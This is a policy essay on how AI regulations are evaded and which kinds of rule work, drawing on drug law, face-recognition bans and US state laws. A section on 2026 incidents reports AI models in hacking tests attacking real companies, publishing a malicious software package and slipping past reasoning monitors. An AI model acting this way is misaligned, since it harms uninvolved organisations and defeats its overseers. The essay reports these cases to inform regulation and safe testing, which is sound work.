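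Austin's resolution already covered "information obtained" from face recognition as well as its use, so a better definition wouldn't have helped. Violations were hard to detect because investigators rarely mention face recognition in their reports, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it. San Francisco's police made at least five requests to outside agencies after the city's 2019 ban, none of which produced a match. The department admitted that the requests broke the rules, but it faced no consequences from the city.

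The bans may still have prevented many searches. All 13 Austin results span about 20 months, and a large police force with its own licence would probably have run many more searches in that time. But nobody knows how many requests left no record. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, says officers also circulated pictures of suspects to other agencies, which might run the search without being asked. The police department calls this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

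The wording of other cities' rules left larger loopholes. Officials in some Massachusetts cities said their bans allowed them to use face-recognition results from other agencies, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021). In New Orleans, a 2022 ordinance limited police searches to certain violent crimes and required trained examiners to check them. But a private non-profit ran its own network of 200 face-recognition cameras and sent alerts to officers' phones. The city had written the ordinance on the assumption that the police would do the searching, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025). The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests before the police department said it would suspend their use.

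New York's police have a policy against comparing suspects with images outside an approved collection. In one case, a fire marshal with access to the face-search service Clearview AI helped a detective identify a protester. A judge later dismissed the case. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* describes her ruling, which sets out the emails between the marshal and the detective. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants, quotes the court as finding that the police had relied on the fire department to do "what the NYPD could not".

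### Open-weight models as substitutes

When a commercial AI service refuses a request, the user can often turn to an open-weight model, which they can download and run without the service's filters. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

How well an open-weight model can replace a closed one depends on the task. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. That gap doesn't matter to someone who wants a fake nude, since open image models have produced those for years. Narrow scientific tools may not need a leading model either. The two researchers who turned a drug-discovery program towards toxins in 2021 had built it from public data and software, and they ran it on a six-year-old laptop.

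For hacking, a few months still matter. Suppose the lag is six months and the length of hacking task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February. The best closed model could then handle tasks

2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4

times as long as the best open one. A single generation of OpenAI's models decided whether they could break into the institute's hardest simulated network. But the open models would reach today's closed level in six months if the lag stayed the same, so a restriction on the leading companies buys roughly that much time for any given level of skill. For easier tasks, such as the exploit behind the June export controls, which eight other models could reproduce, it may buy none.

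### Combining permitted tools

A harmful project usually has several stages, most of which look ordinary on their own. Someone can split them across different models, accounts or companies, so that no supplier sees the whole project. A filter that checks one request at a time may allow every stage, and a test of one model can't measure what several tools do together.

Chip buyers could similarly combine a larger number of smaller chips. Mondaq's *US Further Tightens Export Controls and Further Restricts China's Access* explains that the 2023 density limit was partly meant to prevent this. AI services have no equally simple measure. A company can look for suspicious patterns across one customer's requests, but it can't see what that customer asks other companies' services. To pool that information, companies would have to show private queries to competitors.

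Combining tools takes planning and skill, which rules out many casual offenders. AI agents that plan work and call other software will probably make it easier. If the project ends in a physical product, a rule may work better when applied to that step. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that chemical-synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous toxins and their ingredients. This check would apply no matter which models a customer used to design the molecule.

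### Banning an effect instead of a list

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls substances on a list. The government adds a substance, or a family of substances with a common chemical core, after its advisers have gathered evidence of harm. From the late 2000s, chemists kept altering molecules just enough that the list no longer covered them, and shops sold the results as "legal highs". Temporary bans, introduced in 2011, were quicker, but the government still had to name the substance.

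The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 was meant to stop chemists from evading drug bans by slightly altering banned molecules. It prohibits supplying, producing or importing any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect" for people to consume, with exemptions that include alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. An altered molecule is still covered if it affects the mind, and if it doesn't, drug users have no reason to buy it.

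The government's expert advisers disliked the breadth of the bill. In ACMD's *Psychoactive Substances Bill* (2015), a letter to the Home Secretary, they said it was "almost impossible" to list every desirable exemption and worried about the effect on harmless herbal remedies and laboratory research. They wanted to limit the ban to "novel" substances, but according to a later ACMD report, the Home Secretary thought that word unworkable. The advisers also warned that only human experience can definitively show that a substance is psychoactive, and that laboratory tests of how it acts on cells might not convince a court.

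Sellers challenged the definition in court. Some argued that the nitrous oxide they sold for recreation was an exempt medicine, or that it wasn't psychoactive. Others disputed the laboratory evidence on synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), the courts sided with the government in all three kinds of case. The review found no known evidence that the Act had harmed exempt activities or trades, so after two years the worst fears that the definition was too broad had not come true. The definition was still hard to interpret. According to BuzzFeed News' *Poppers Are Not Covered By New Legal High Ban, Say Experts*, Members of Parliament voted for the bill believing that it covered "poppers", a popular inhalant, and the expert advisers then concluded that it didn't.

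An effect-based AI rule would probably need many more exemptions than a similar ban on psychoactive products, because most of those that society wants to keep fit into a few familiar groups, such as coffee, beer and medicines. A ban on "any software capable of following a person through video" would cover Track, but it would also cover a program that helps a family find a lost child at a fairground, a sports broadcaster's player-tracking system and a shop's tool for measuring queues. Legislators could exempt each one or limit the ban to police use, but the narrower ban might again miss a private network like the one in New Orleans.

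### What the British ban achieved

Open sale of the new drugs almost stopped. Police forces identified 332 retailers that no longer sold them and 31 specialist shops that had closed. Use also fell, but some supply moved to street dealers. The table shows the main changes reported in the Home Office review. Survey and treatment figures compare 2015/16 with 2016/17, and the other figures compare periods just before and after the Act.

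| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16–59 in England and Wales who had used the new drugs in the past year | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| The same, aged 16–24 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Users who last got them from a shop* | 25% | 13% |
| Adults in treatment for them in English prisons and other secure settings | 3,609 | 4,816 |
| Deaths involving them, England and Wales | 42 | 30 |
| Deaths involving them, Scotland | 125 | 304 |

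*The later survey also counted nitrous oxide.

The ban probably caused the fall in general use, from about 244,000 people to 143,000. Overall use of other illegal drugs did not fall, and prices of the new drugs rose. A support organisation in Scotland reported that the price of a gram of synthetic cannabinoids had risen from £7 to £12 over three years. People who could easily do without the drugs seem to have given them up, while prisoners and many homeless users did not. Use of nitrous oxide barely changed. The ban's effect is hard to isolate because the ban covered the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected region for comparison, and because the government moved one large group of synthetic cannabinoids onto the older list in December 2016.

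Longer studies of deaths are more discouraging. *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (Deen, Claridge and colleagues, 2021) compared the three years before the Act with the three years after it. Deaths in which tests detected the new drugs rose from 91 to 202, while other drug-related deaths rose by 8 per cent. Detections of new stimulants fell from 36 to 8, but those of synthetic cannabinoids rose from 38 to 157. Deaths involving cocaine, an older stimulant, rose from 1,346 to 2,393. Some people may have switched to it from the banned stimulants, although cocaine deaths were already rising before the Act.

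Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026), in *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, suggest that where a ban on new psychoactive drugs applies can matter more than its wording. Most of these drugs came from China. Synthetic cannabinoids appeared 112 times in British post-mortem tests in 2021, despite the British bans. China banned whole families of them in May 2021, and in 2022 they appeared 14 times. The study only compares dates, so it can't prove that the Chinese ban caused this sharp fall.

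The AI equivalent of the chemical factory is a developer that releases open weights, and the developers that European and American regulators would need to control are often in China too. Control at the source would also work less well than it did for drugs, because dealers run out of a drug when the factory stops making it, whereas people can keep copying a model they have downloaded. A rule on developers can therefore prevent new releases but can't withdraw models that are already out.

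### How much a ban prevents

Substitution can be built into an estimate of what a ban achieves. Take an invented capability that people would use harmfully 1,000 times a year. Ninety per cent of those uses run on services the ban reaches, and the ban stops 80 per cent of the uses on those services. Sixty per cent of the people it stops then find a substitute. If each of them accounts for one use, the ban blocks

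1,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 720 uses,

but it prevents only

720 × (1 − 0.6) = 288.

The other 432 happen somewhere else. A regulator who counted blocked requests would overstate the benefit by a factor of 2.5.

| Change to the assumptions | Harmful uses prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 288 |
| The ban reaches every service that people first try | 320 |
| The ban stops every use on the services it reaches | 360 |
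| Both of these | 400 |
| Only 30% of those stopped find a substitute | 504 |
| 90% of those stopped find a substitute | 72 |

Substitution, where people turn to another service, matters most here. Cutting it by ten percentage points prevents another 72 harmful uses, while improving blocking by ten points prevents another 36 and increasing reach by ten points prevents another 32. Even perfect enforcement against the services people try first would prevent only 400 harmful uses if 60 per cent went elsewhere.

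Substitution is also the hardest of the three numbers to measure. A company can count the requests it blocks, but its logs don't show what a customer does after leaving for an open-weight model. Even with national surveys, the Home Office had too little evidence to say whether drug users in the general population had switched to something else.

The calculation assumes that a substitute does the same harm as the original. If each substituted use did half as much, the ban would prevent harm equal to 504 original uses. If it did twice as much, the 432 substituted uses would cause more harm than the 720 blocked ones, and the ban would make matters worse. With 60 per cent substitution, the break-even point is a substitute

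1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67

times as harmful. Cocaine may be such a substitute for some of the banned stimulants. An open-weight model is usually less capable than the service it replaces, but it keeps no records for the police and no company can close the user's account. For fraud or harassment, where investigators might have used those records, the loss could outweigh the gain from a weaker tool.

### When delay and friction are enough

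A ban that prevents 288 out of 1,000 harmful uses may be well worth having if each use would do serious damage and the ban barely hinders legitimate users. Anderljung and Hazell make this point about toxins, conceding that some people could train their own model but arguing that it is still desirable to reduce the number who can cause harm. They also cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in filtering it, even though spammers regularly get round individual filters.

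Delay is most useful when defenders use the time to improve defences. Suppose the 432 substituted uses are attacks on software, it takes six months to find a substitute or for one to become good enough, and defenders repair a quarter of the flaws in the meantime. The restriction then prevents another 108 attacks, for a total of 396. If nobody repairs anything, the restriction only delays the 432 attacks. A restriction that also keeps the model from defenders, as the June export controls did, makes them less able to use the delay.

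Making a capability harder to get deters people who won't make much effort. The British drug ban deterred many casual users but few prisoners, and AI restrictions will probably also deter casual users more than determined ones. A teenager who would undress a classmate's photograph in a free app may not bother to install an open model, whereas a blackmailer will. Such restrictions are therefore valuable against fake nudes, since many offenders may be casual. They offer less protection against biological weapons, because one determined group could do most of the harm.

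Less exact rules can also be harder to get round. Anderljung and Hazell observe that people can skirt a precisely described line, which is why tax authorities don't publish exactly how they detect fraud. Nvidia could hardly have designed the A800 without knowing the bandwidth limit. But honest companies need to know the limit too. The requirement to give notice of chips just below it is a sensible compromise, because the limit stays public and officials get an early look at those chips.

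### Broader rules have their own ways round

Nvidia's case is also evidence against broad rules, because its chips were just under a general hardware limit rather than a limit on one dangerous use. A developer could similarly stay under a compute threshold by ending a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations when duties begin at 10²⁶, even without using loopholes in how the law counts operations. Requiring notice from half the threshold would make this harder to hide. A developer might also avoid a company revenue threshold by putting its model into a subsidiary with little revenue, which is why California adds up the revenue of affiliated companies.

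Companies can also move to another place to get round a rule. Before the British drug ban, 104 websites that apparently sold the new drugs operated from the UK. When the ban began, 17 of them announced a move to the EU. Uber took its self-driving cars to Arizona. An AI company gains little by moving its head office if the law applies to whatever it sells in a country, as the EU's does, because it still has to comply or give up that market. Moving works better against a rule that depends on where a company trains its models or employs its staff.

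A company can also get round a rule by not releasing its model. If the duties begin at release, the company can use the model internally for years to write software, do research or train smaller models for sale. A capability ban that covers only supply to customers has the same gap. Rules aimed at the developer can cover internal use, but outsiders have no product to test, so they must rely on auditors or employees to discover a breach.

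| Way round | Rule on one capability | Rule on the whole model | Rule on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign the product | Easy if the rule names a method, hard if it names an effect | Helps only if it lowers the measure that triggers the rule | Little help |
| Use another supplier | Works if anyone outside the rule has the capability | Works if a comparable model is exempt | Works if a comparable developer is exempt |
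| Combine permitted tools | Often works | Works if each model is below the threshold | Harder if developers must study such combinations |
| Stay below a threshold | Possible if a test score triggers the rule | Possible with a compute threshold | Possible with a compute or revenue threshold |
| Relocate | Little help if the law covers all local sales | Little help if the law covers all local sales | Can help if the law depends on where the company operates |
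| Keep the model inside the company | Works if the rule covers only supply | Works if duties begin at release | Hard if the rule covers internal use, but breaches are difficult to detect |

Broad rules largely prevent evasion by redesign, which is the easiest way round a badly worded capability ban. They do much less to stop people switching to other suppliers, so the substitution calculation applies to them too. A rule that takes a whole model off the market may even increase substitution, because the model's legitimate users also have to go elsewhere. Their money then helps the exempt supplier improve the model that the remaining offenders will use.

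## What is the case for regulating the whole system or the developer?

Supporters of broad rules mostly rely on four arguments. General-purpose models do too many things for a regulator to write a rule for each. Some dangerous abilities will appear before anyone has listed them. The harm a model does depends on who uses it and where, which favours rules on AI systems in particular settings. Some of the risk comes from how a company behaves, which favours rules on the company. Companies also find it harder to design around a rule on a whole model or a developer, but supporters rely less on this argument.

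### Too many uses for one rulebook

*Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. Models vary in both design and use. Developers choose different architectures, data and training methods, and the same model may write recipes, check contracts and summarise medical notes. The problems vary too. A chatbot that invents court cases harms people differently from one that encourages a teenager to hurt herself.

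This variety makes design standards hard to write, since even the developer hasn't foreseen every use. A simple prohibition can also fail to prevent the harm it targets. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as an input to an AI model. The model could still discriminate by using postcodes as a proxy for race, and the ban might stop its developer from detecting the problem.

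Performance standards work better when a model has one well-defined job. Suppose a restaurant uses a model to take orders, and a regulator sets a standard for how many orders it must get right. The restaurant then lets customers ask the same model about allergies. A wrong answer could kill someone, but the standard covers only orders.

Coglianese and Crum conclude that preventing harm must depend mainly on management-based rules, supported by disclosure and liability. A developer would have to keep a safety plan up to date and give users a way to report problems. Regulators or outside auditors would check both the plan and what the company did, and would demand more from developers whose models are more dangerous or have already caused trouble.

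The argument is strong against design or performance standards meant to govern everything a model does. It is much weaker against a rule on one known harm, because a legislature can ban fake nudes without knowing anything about recipes or contracts. Coglianese and Crum accept such narrow rules. They suggest that a regulator could require a chatbot to give crisis line details when somebody asks how to harm themselves, and leave everything else to the developer's wider plan.

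### Dangers that nobody has listed

A list of forbidden capabilities covers only those its drafters thought of. The EU took just over eleven months to get from Grok's picture-editing feature to a ban in force, even though the harm was obvious. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a law on the most advanced AI should help the public and government find out which dangers are real. It can't do that if it applies only after someone has established the danger.

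They add that such a law would also reward weak testing, whereas a general duty to investigate applies whatever the company finds.

But requiring developers to look for dangers works only as well as they search, and companies miss things too. A legislature can also do both, restricting the dangers it knows about and requiring developers to look for others.

### Harm and context

In 2024 the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that asking whether a model is safe usually makes no sense until you say where and how people will use it. Their best example is phishing. The malicious part of a phishing email is often an attachment that the model has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

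Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same about biology and propaganda. In biology, they say, most of a would-be attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context himself. They therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, close to where the harm happens. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

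They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They first included non-consensual intimate images, then removed them because of the same consent problem that affects filters under the EU's ban. They still think it is reasonable for a model to refuse to make any nudes, since legitimate users lose much less than they would if it refused to write emails.

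The argument holds up well for text that somebody else turns into a weapon, but less well for hacking. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor cited work finding that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, but models have since broken into a hardened simulated network with no human help. A model that carries out an attack has access to far more of the context than one that writes a single email, although it may still lack information about whether the target's owner has given permission.

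A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that a blanket statement either way doesn't help, which seems right. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules on uses also leave a gap, because they put duties on users, who can't be expected to notice that a model is deceiving them.

### The company as the target

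Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced AI. They compare such a company to a bank. Financial regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can mostly examine one product at a time, since a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later.

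They describe several risks that a rule on individual models would miss. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below any threshold. It might own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Neither model would necessarily be very dangerous alone, but someone could use them together.

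Regulating the company also avoids the need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and re-equip models, so a law that requires a safety report for each new one has to specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in anything it is training, storing or selling, and report major decisions between those reports.

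As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Spending is easier to track than the technical details of training, and the list of covered companies would change slowly. But the threshold is high. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $100 million, as Pistillo and Villalobos estimated in early 2025, a company could pay for nine in a year without being covered, provided it spent little on anything else.

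Ball and Ramakrishnan address the worry that a company would split its spending between subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms train the most advanced models that the split would be obvious.

### The break-ins of 2026

Incidents in 2026 tested all of these arguments. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January.

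All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside firm, Irregular. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the internet.

In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, so it attacked the real one in four runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it.

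Claude Mythos 5 took more steps. It found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist, and decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library for Python software. Publishing required an email address, and getting an email address required a phone number. The model tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one, failed, and eventually found a free email provider. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it obtained there to get further into that company's systems.

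An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the system as real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from various points. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

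The break-ins required some hacking ability, an open connection, and a model that carried on despite signs that the targets were real. The hacking ability didn't have to be exceptional. In the three incidents disclosed in July, the models relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords and found no complex flaws.

Of the three, willingness is the most relevant to the argument about context. Anthropic's longer assessment, published on 9 September, describes simulations that imitated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of runs, against about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The situation was the same for each model, so part of the danger lay in the model. Context also mattered, because Opus 4.7 became much less likely to go ahead when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The newer models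 always correctly described their surroundings as simulated before they did harm, so the 30 per cent figure may not apply to real systems.

A fifth case makes it hard for Anthropic's critics to maintain that the connection was the main failure, though that would otherwise be a fair criticism. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, and nothing was misconfigured. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

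### Which rule would have reached them?

| Cause | Rule that could have reached it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to hack | A limit on the capability itself | Defenders lose the ability too, and a rule on supply doesn't cover tests |
| Open connection | A duty on the developer to contain its tests and check its contractors | A government tester is outside the rule |
| Willingness to do harm | A duty to test the whole model for dangerous tendencies | Anthropic's own tests missed the problem |

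A rule that forbids supplying hacking ability without safeguards would have made no difference, because no customer was involved. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, but the testers had turned such filters off to measure what the models could do. A law triggered by capability tests depends on tests like these, and the more of them it requires, the more carefully someone has to contain them.

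Rules on particular uses wouldn't have applied either. Nobody was using the models to sort job applicants or run a power station.

A whole-model rule comes closer. The EU's code of practice lists lawlessness and misalignment with human intent among the tendencies developers should consider. Anthropic tested for such tendencies before release and had seen milder versions of the same behaviour in earlier models. But it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. A duty to test would have helped only if a regulator or an outside tester had thought of such an exercise.

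A duty on the developer to run its tests safely would probably have done the most, since it could have prevented all four incidents at Irregular. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that its earlier security drive had overlooked evaluations, above all those run by outsiders. Organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a list of practices. They should

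- run hacking tests without internet access by default, and check the connection before each evaluation;
- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test;
- confirm that the exercise has a solution;
- state which targets are allowed; and
- watch each run live and stop it if the model leaves the permitted area.

Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," rather than as factual statements, such as "You do not have internet access." If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still clearly applies, but the factual statement is false, and the model may use it to dismiss evidence of the connection.

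These are quite detailed design standards. A regulator could write them now, though no legislature could have in 2025. This suggests that management-based and prescriptive rules work best in sequence, with companies first finding out what goes wrong and the regulator then turning what they learn into requirements for everyone.

### Developer rules now in place

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which are developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above a high compute threshold, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

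A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. When it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one, it must also publish a report. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the report's contents, including intended uses, restrictions, the results of the risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

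Anthropic probably would not have had to report the break-ins under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Its definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if that points to a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the four incidents, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. The law targets the right kind of company and problem, but its reporting duty seems to start too late.

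New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The larger difference is in enforcement, as New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules and take incident reports from the public as well as from companies.

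The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to the first deadlines.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above a compute threshold, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
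| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish model reports, report serious incidents | The same, supervised by a new state office | Form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| Next step | Yearly review of the law's definitions from January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in law |

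The Accord goes further than the state laws in one respect, since it commits companies to outside auditors. But it is also the easiest to abandon, because no court can enforce it. A company that misses the December deadline has broken a promise to the president, which may matter a lot to a firm that depends on export licences.

The state penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for the laws to apply in full. The EU can fine a large company up to 7 per cent of annual revenue for breaking its nudification ban.

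### Does compulsory planning work?

The best-known evidence comes from toxic chemicals. During the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review how they used these chemicals and write plans to reduce them, but let the factories choose their own goals and methods. The economist Lori Bennear (2007) used records from about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those under planning laws with plants elsewhere. Releases fell more at the plants that had to plan, and those plants were also more likely to change their processes to create less pollution in the first place.

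That is encouraging, because a law that required only a plan seems to have changed what factories did. But factories estimate and report their own releases, so some of the improvement could be in the reporting. The states that passed these laws may also have differed from the others in ways that a comparison can't fully account for.

Coglianese and Crum also cite Minor and Parrett (2017), who studied an American rule on fruit juice. Illness from juice fell after the rule took effect. The rule requires producers to identify where contamination could enter and to control those points. But it also sets a performance standard, which requires producers to cut the most resistant relevant germ by a factor of 100,000. The study therefore can't show how much of the decline came from the planning alone.

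It will be harder to learn whether planning works for AI. Factories release chemicals every day, so a researcher can see a change within a few years. But even if safety plans halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from about 90 per cent to 95 per cent, so the outcome would not show whether the plans had worked. Regulators would have to count lesser events, such as models leaving their test environments, which companies would need to report.

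### Paperwork and vague duties

The most common complaint about management-based rules is that a company can write an excellent plan and ignore it. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may "go through the motions" and propose regular auditing. Auditors would have to do more than read documents, because a plan can look sound on paper but rely on safeguards that don't work. For example, Anthropic tested one set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitors missed the incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

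Companies complain that they can't tell what a general duty requires. New York Governor Kathy Hochul raised a similar concern when she signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, objecting to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended Act follows California's wording and lets a new office fill in the details.

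That reply is sensible, but each detail that makes compliance clearer also gives companies something to satisfy without thinking. For example, a rule that tests must run without internet access is easy to check, but it would not have stopped the OpenAI models that broke out of a sealed environment.

### Relying on the company's judgement

California doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and describes them in its framework, so a company that sets them high can comply while taking risks that a more cautious rival wouldn't. Publishing the frameworks helps, because outsiders can compare them and embarrass the developers with the weakest ones. The minimum standards due under the Accord could help more, if they are demanding.

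A company also interprets its own accidents. On 30 July Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and said the models arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation. Six weeks later it withdrew much of that account. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

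Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, and it published its first account only a week after the search began. But a regulator who had closed the case in August would have recorded the cause as a wiring fault. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent evaluator, access to its records and staff. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic couldn't at first reach the third, so without the company's own search, perhaps nobody would have known about them.

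### Burdens on harmless uses

Broad rules can burden people who pose no danger, and rules on how AI is used are often the worst in this respect. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies whose AI systems make decisions that materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or medical care. It defined a decision so broadly that it might have covered an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

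Rules on large developers avoid most of this, because the employer has no duties under SB 53. These rules can still burden users indirectly. A company that must show it has dealt with biological risk may block far more biology than it needs to, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. Neither state law requires the company to consider what virologists lose.

### What small firms build

The thresholds that spare small companies also exempt those that do harm. A nudification business with a turnover of €5 million has about a hundredth of the revenue that would bring it fully under the state laws, and it would run an open-weight model that somebody else trained. No framework published by Google or OpenAI would affect it. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (AGORA, *California SB 53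 September 2025*, 2025).

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the most advanced ones, rules on the leading companies will still be necessary but may not be adequate. Restricting who may possess powerful models might then be justified, but it would threaten personal liberty and might not work without agreement between governments. They would also spend heavily on protecting hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, partly by using the leading models for defence. They say they have no very good answer on how to regulate everything behind the frontier.

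## What does each approach cost to enforce, and who pays?

A regulator has a limited budget and competes with AI companies for the same experts, so a legislature can't expect it to enforce a separate ban on every known danger and also supervise every large developer. If the regulator lacks the money or experts to enforce a law, the law mainly restrains companies that would have been careful anyway.

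Somebody has to write the rule, find out whom it covers, test their products, prove breaches and keep the rule up to date. Mistakes also do harm, mostly to users who lose a harmless product and to victims of a dangerous one that the regulator cleared.

| Cost | Rule on one capability | Rule on the developer | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | High, because drafters need a definition and often a threshold | Lower, because the company writes its own plan | Taxpayers |
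| Finding who is covered | High, because almost any model might have the capability | Low, because few companies are large enough | Taxpayers, or developers that must test themselves |
| Testing | Repeats for each capability and model | One large audit | Developers, or taxpayers if the government tests |
| Proving a breach | Low for a visible feature, high for inadequate safeguards | High, because the sides can dispute what a good plan is | Both sides |
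| Updating | Frequent | Less frequent for the law, constant for the company's plan | Taxpayers and developers |
| Errors | Harm from dangers not on the list | Harm from dangers the company overlooked, or lost uses if it is too cautious | Users and victims |

### Precise and vague commands

The legal economist Louis Kaplow worked out when making a law precise is worth the cost. A speed limit is a precise command, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a vague one. Kaplow calls the vague kind a "standard", which is not the same as a "performance standard". A precise command costs more to write because the legislature must settle the details in advance, but a vague one costs more to apply because every driver has to guess what it means and every court has to decide.

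Let *w* be the cost of writing a command and *a* the cost of applying it once, with *p* for precise and *v* for vague. The precise command is cheaper overall if people apply it more than

*n* = (*w*ₚ − *w*ᵥ) ÷ (*a*ᵥ − *a*ₚ)

times. Suppose a precise hacking threshold costs £5 million to write and £50,000 to apply, while a vague duty to "prevent serious misuse" costs £1 million to write and £250,000 to apply. The break-even point is £4 million ÷ £200,000 = 20 applications.

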